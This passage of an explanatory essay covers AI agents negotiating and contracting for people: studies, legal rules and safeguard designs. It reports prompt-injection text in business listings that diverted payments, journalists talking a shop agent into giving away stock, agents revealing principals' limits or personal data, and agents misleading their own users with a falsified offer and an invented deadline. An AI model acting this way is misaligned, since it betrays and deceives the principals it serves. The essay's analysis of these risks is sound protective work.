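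The agents did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves, and when the search returned longer lists. When the list grew from 3 to 100 businesses, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also chose the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 when it hired contractors. Taking the first of several equal offers does the customer no harm, but the same habit excludes a better offer that arrives later.

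A formal agent does have an advantage here, because the method that selected supplier 3 gives the same result for the same set of offers, whatever order they arrive in. The agent still needs a rule for when to stop collecting offers.

Bansal and colleagues also had businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some claimed false awards or made up reviews, some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and some disguised commands as system instructions, a technique called prompt injection. The disguised commands often diverted every payment to the manipulator when the customers' agents ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open models. None of the tactics had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

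Ordinary conversation can be enough to make an agent act against its principal's interests. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), journalists in the Wall Street Journal newsroom talked a shop's AI agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. A formal agent with a minimum price for each item could not have given its stock away, because no message could have changed the minimum.

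### Deals that breach a duty

In American law, a human agent owes the principal loyalty, confidentiality, candour, diligence and obedience to the limits of the agent's authority. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turns these duties into automatic checks on a negotiation's log. The test has 252 situations, such as refunds and medical bills, and the other side uses each of seven tactics in each one. The agent may accept good offers without asking, must ask its principal about weaker ones, and must refuse anything below a limit. A run counts as a success if the agent reaches the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality.

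Liu tested 17 open-weight language models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, and several agents with fixed rules.

| Agent | Successful runs | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Careful fixed rules | 92% | 0.70 |
| The same rules, but the agent reveals its principal's limit | 0% | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best language model | 75% | 0.32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 0.12 |
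| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B, one of the two weakest | 6% | −0.01 |

The language-model agents breached at least one of the three duties in 48% of the deals they made. All but one of the models revealed their principal's limit more often than they broke it. Principals sometimes tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the deals made after that met the old limit but not the new one. In one run, the other side's message included a fake compliance check that asked for a passport number and home address, and Gemma-4-12B supplied both.

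The comparison favours fixed rules in some ways. Liu knew how the scenarios were generated when writing the careful agent, and the agent received its limits as numbers, so it never had to work out what the principal wanted. The other side also exploits a revealed limit perfectly, which language models often fail to do. The test included none of the leading companies' strongest models, so it provides little evidence about them. Still, revealing a limit is clearly harmful, since one added sentence removed the careful agent's entire gain.

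### Whether users notice a bad deal

In Project Deal, people could judge deals that agents had made for them. Anthropic interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, gave each a $100 budget, and let Claude agents trade on their behalf for a week without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which the deals were not carried out. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. On average, for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus agents also closed about two more deals each.

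People rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is balanced. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate preference for the better agent. The participants also ranked whole bundles of goods, so someone may reasonably have preferred a bundle with a wanted book over one that saved a few dollars. But they saw the results of all four markets side by side, whereas an ordinary user who sees only one deal has nothing to compare it with. If the investor's agent settles at $44.75, the investor sees a rent below its own maximum and cannot tell that a better negotiator might have got $44.50.

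People's instructions to their agents mattered less than which model the agents used. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices, after accounting for the higher prices that aggressive sellers asked for. So a user who knows what they want and explains it well may still get a worse deal than someone with a stronger model.

### Keeping the principal involved

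Approval before signing would probably have caught the second snowboard. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, measured what else a user's involvement changes. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, such as selling a used car. In half of the negotiations, both agents received written preferences and acted alone. In the other half, one agent could consult a user, played by another language model, who had to approve the final deal.

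The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. About half the gain came from a consultation before the talks, and a user who answered only with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you" brought no gain. The improvement was mainly in bargaining over a single price or split. There was no significant effect in two games where the parties could gain by trading several items, so the result may not apply to contracts with many terms.

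Agents also misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of the games with a user. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Users could not see the messages between the agents, so their consent depended on what their own agent told them. A system that asks for approval should therefore show the actual offer next to the agent's summary.

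Users also sometimes tune out repeated requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*. Anthropic's coding agent can instead present a whole plan for the user to edit and approve before work starts. For the lease, the investor could approve the goals, the ranking of the sites and the bargaining range at the outset, then review the final contract, without having to confirm each concession.

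### A language model to read, a solver to decide

Argumentative language models are meant to combine plain language with traceable decisions. Gabriel Freedman, Toni and colleagues developed them to check whether claims are true. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim, can add arguments for and against each of those, and gives every argument a score between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then combines the scores into a verdict, so a user can see which arguments led to it and challenge any of them. In their tests, the method was about as accurate as standard ways of prompting the same models.

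Suppose an agent considers the claim that a supplier will deliver on time, with one argument on each side and a neutral starting score of 0.5. In a common formula for such frameworks, the result is

0.5 + 0.5 × (score of the argument for − score of the argument against)

If the model scores the supplier's good record at 0.8 and reports of a strike at 0.6, the result is 0.6 and the agent accepts the claim. If it scores the strike reports at 0.9 instead, the result is 0.45 and the agent rejects the claim. The arithmetic is exact and easy to check, but the outcome depends on the model's guess about the strike. The agent would need another source, such as delivery records, to check that guess.

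The same weakness appears when a model extracts a principal's wishes. Suppose the investor writes, "We want to be near the port, but another flood would finish us." A model might rank port access above flood safety because the investor mentions it first. The solver would then wrongly choose site B, which floods. The investor may trust the result too much because the solver's reasoning from the extracted ranking is valid. Vasileiou, Toni and colleagues propose having a model draft such inputs, but this saves effort only if checking the draft is easier than writing it.

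Three precautions would reduce the risk. The agent can show the investor what the extracted ranks imply for actual sites, as described above for misstated ranks. It can record the other side's statements as assumptions open to challenge, never as facts, goals or limits, so that a sentence hidden in the manager's message cannot change the investor's instructions. The solver can withhold the reservation value from the model that writes the messages, so that the model cannot reveal it.

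The last precaution builds on an existing idea, as *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) notes that earlier negotiation systems had already separated strategic decisions from language generation. Liu's results show why separate checks on deals are not enough. On the one model tested, a program that checked binding actions removed nearly all unauthorised agreements but did nothing to prevent disclosures, because it did not inspect messages.

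A lease negotiation would be a harder test of this design than checking claims, because the other side writes some of the text the model reads and may want the model to misread it.

### The case for delegating and the case against

The case for delegating is strongest when a contract would otherwise not be negotiated at all. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that automation can extend bargaining to suppliers that a firm could not afford to deal with one by one. Agents can also save time. According to MIT (2026), a platform built by its students can cut the time farmers and food buyers need to reach a deal from days to 22 seconds. People seem to like the service, since 46% of those Anthropic asked after Project Deal said they would pay for it.

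An agent's results should also be compared with what the principal would do without it. A small buyer may dislike haggling or have no time for it, and then even a mediocre agent can get a better deal than the list price.

One objection is that automation repeats mistakes as well as savings, as the same procurement study notes. A human buyer with a wrong belief about delivery costs gets a few contracts wrong before a colleague notices, whereas an agent can repeat the error in thousands. Another objection is that users with weaker models get worse terms and may not realise it.

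The agent's supplier may also have interests that conflict with the user's. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* cites Lina Khan and David Pozen's objection that a for-profit platform cannot reconcile a duty of loyalty to its users with its duty to shareholders. A company that sells negotiating agents to buyers and earns fees from sellers would have such a conflict. Formal arguments would help to expose it if users could inspect the rules, because a rule that favoured certain sellers would appear in the derivation.

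Delegation is therefore easiest to justify for tasks such as buying office supplies, where the terms are few, the limits are easy to state and any single mistake would do little harm. A 50-year lease meets none of these conditions, so the investor would do better to use an agent to compare sites, request documents and prepare offers, but make the final decision personally.

### Who is bound

Under general rules on automated contracts, a principal usually cannot escape a contract just because a program made it. Few rules are written specifically for AI models that transact for people. Anthropic went further after Project Deal, writing that policy and legal frameworks for such models "simply don't exist yet".

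Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can't be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent was involved in forming it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The 1999 Act also lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's program, such as typing 100 instead of 10, but this doesn't cover bad bargains made by their own agents.

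The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The Model Law is a template and has no force until a country enacts it. It lets the parties agree on who an automated system's actions are attributed to. Without such an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out. Under an optional provision, the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known this.

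If the investor's agent signs at $46, a dollar above its limit, the investor would probably be bound, because the manager sees an ordinary rent and has no reason to suspect a mistake. The journalists who talked a shop's agent into giving away a PlayStation 5 could hardly claim they had no reason to suspect one. The optional provision therefore protects principals much better against absurd deals than against slightly bad ones, which principals are also less likely to notice.

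A principal also has less legal recourse when its agent is a program rather than a person. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the principal. But commentary in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the summary of American law from which Liu takes the five duties, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as legal agents. An investor whose program overpays would have to seek compensation from the program's supplier, and the contract between them may limit how much the investor can recover.

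For these reasons, a limit should take effect before the agent signs. The investor can have a separate program block any acceptance above $45. Payment systems can add another barrier. Bansal and colleagues describe a Google protocol, developed with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal, in which cryptographically signed "mandates" govern payments by agents. A payment limit alone is not enough for a lease, because the agent could still sign a contract and leave the investor in breach when the payment fails.

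The investor can also tell the manager that its agent may negotiate but that only a director's signature binds the company. This doesn't reveal the highest rent the investor would pay, and the manager can no longer reasonably treat the agent's acceptance as final. The manager may respond by holding back its best offer, since the investor could use the approval step to ask for more. For a lease in Vietnam, the extra step adds little work, because the parties have to put the lease in writing and register it anyway.
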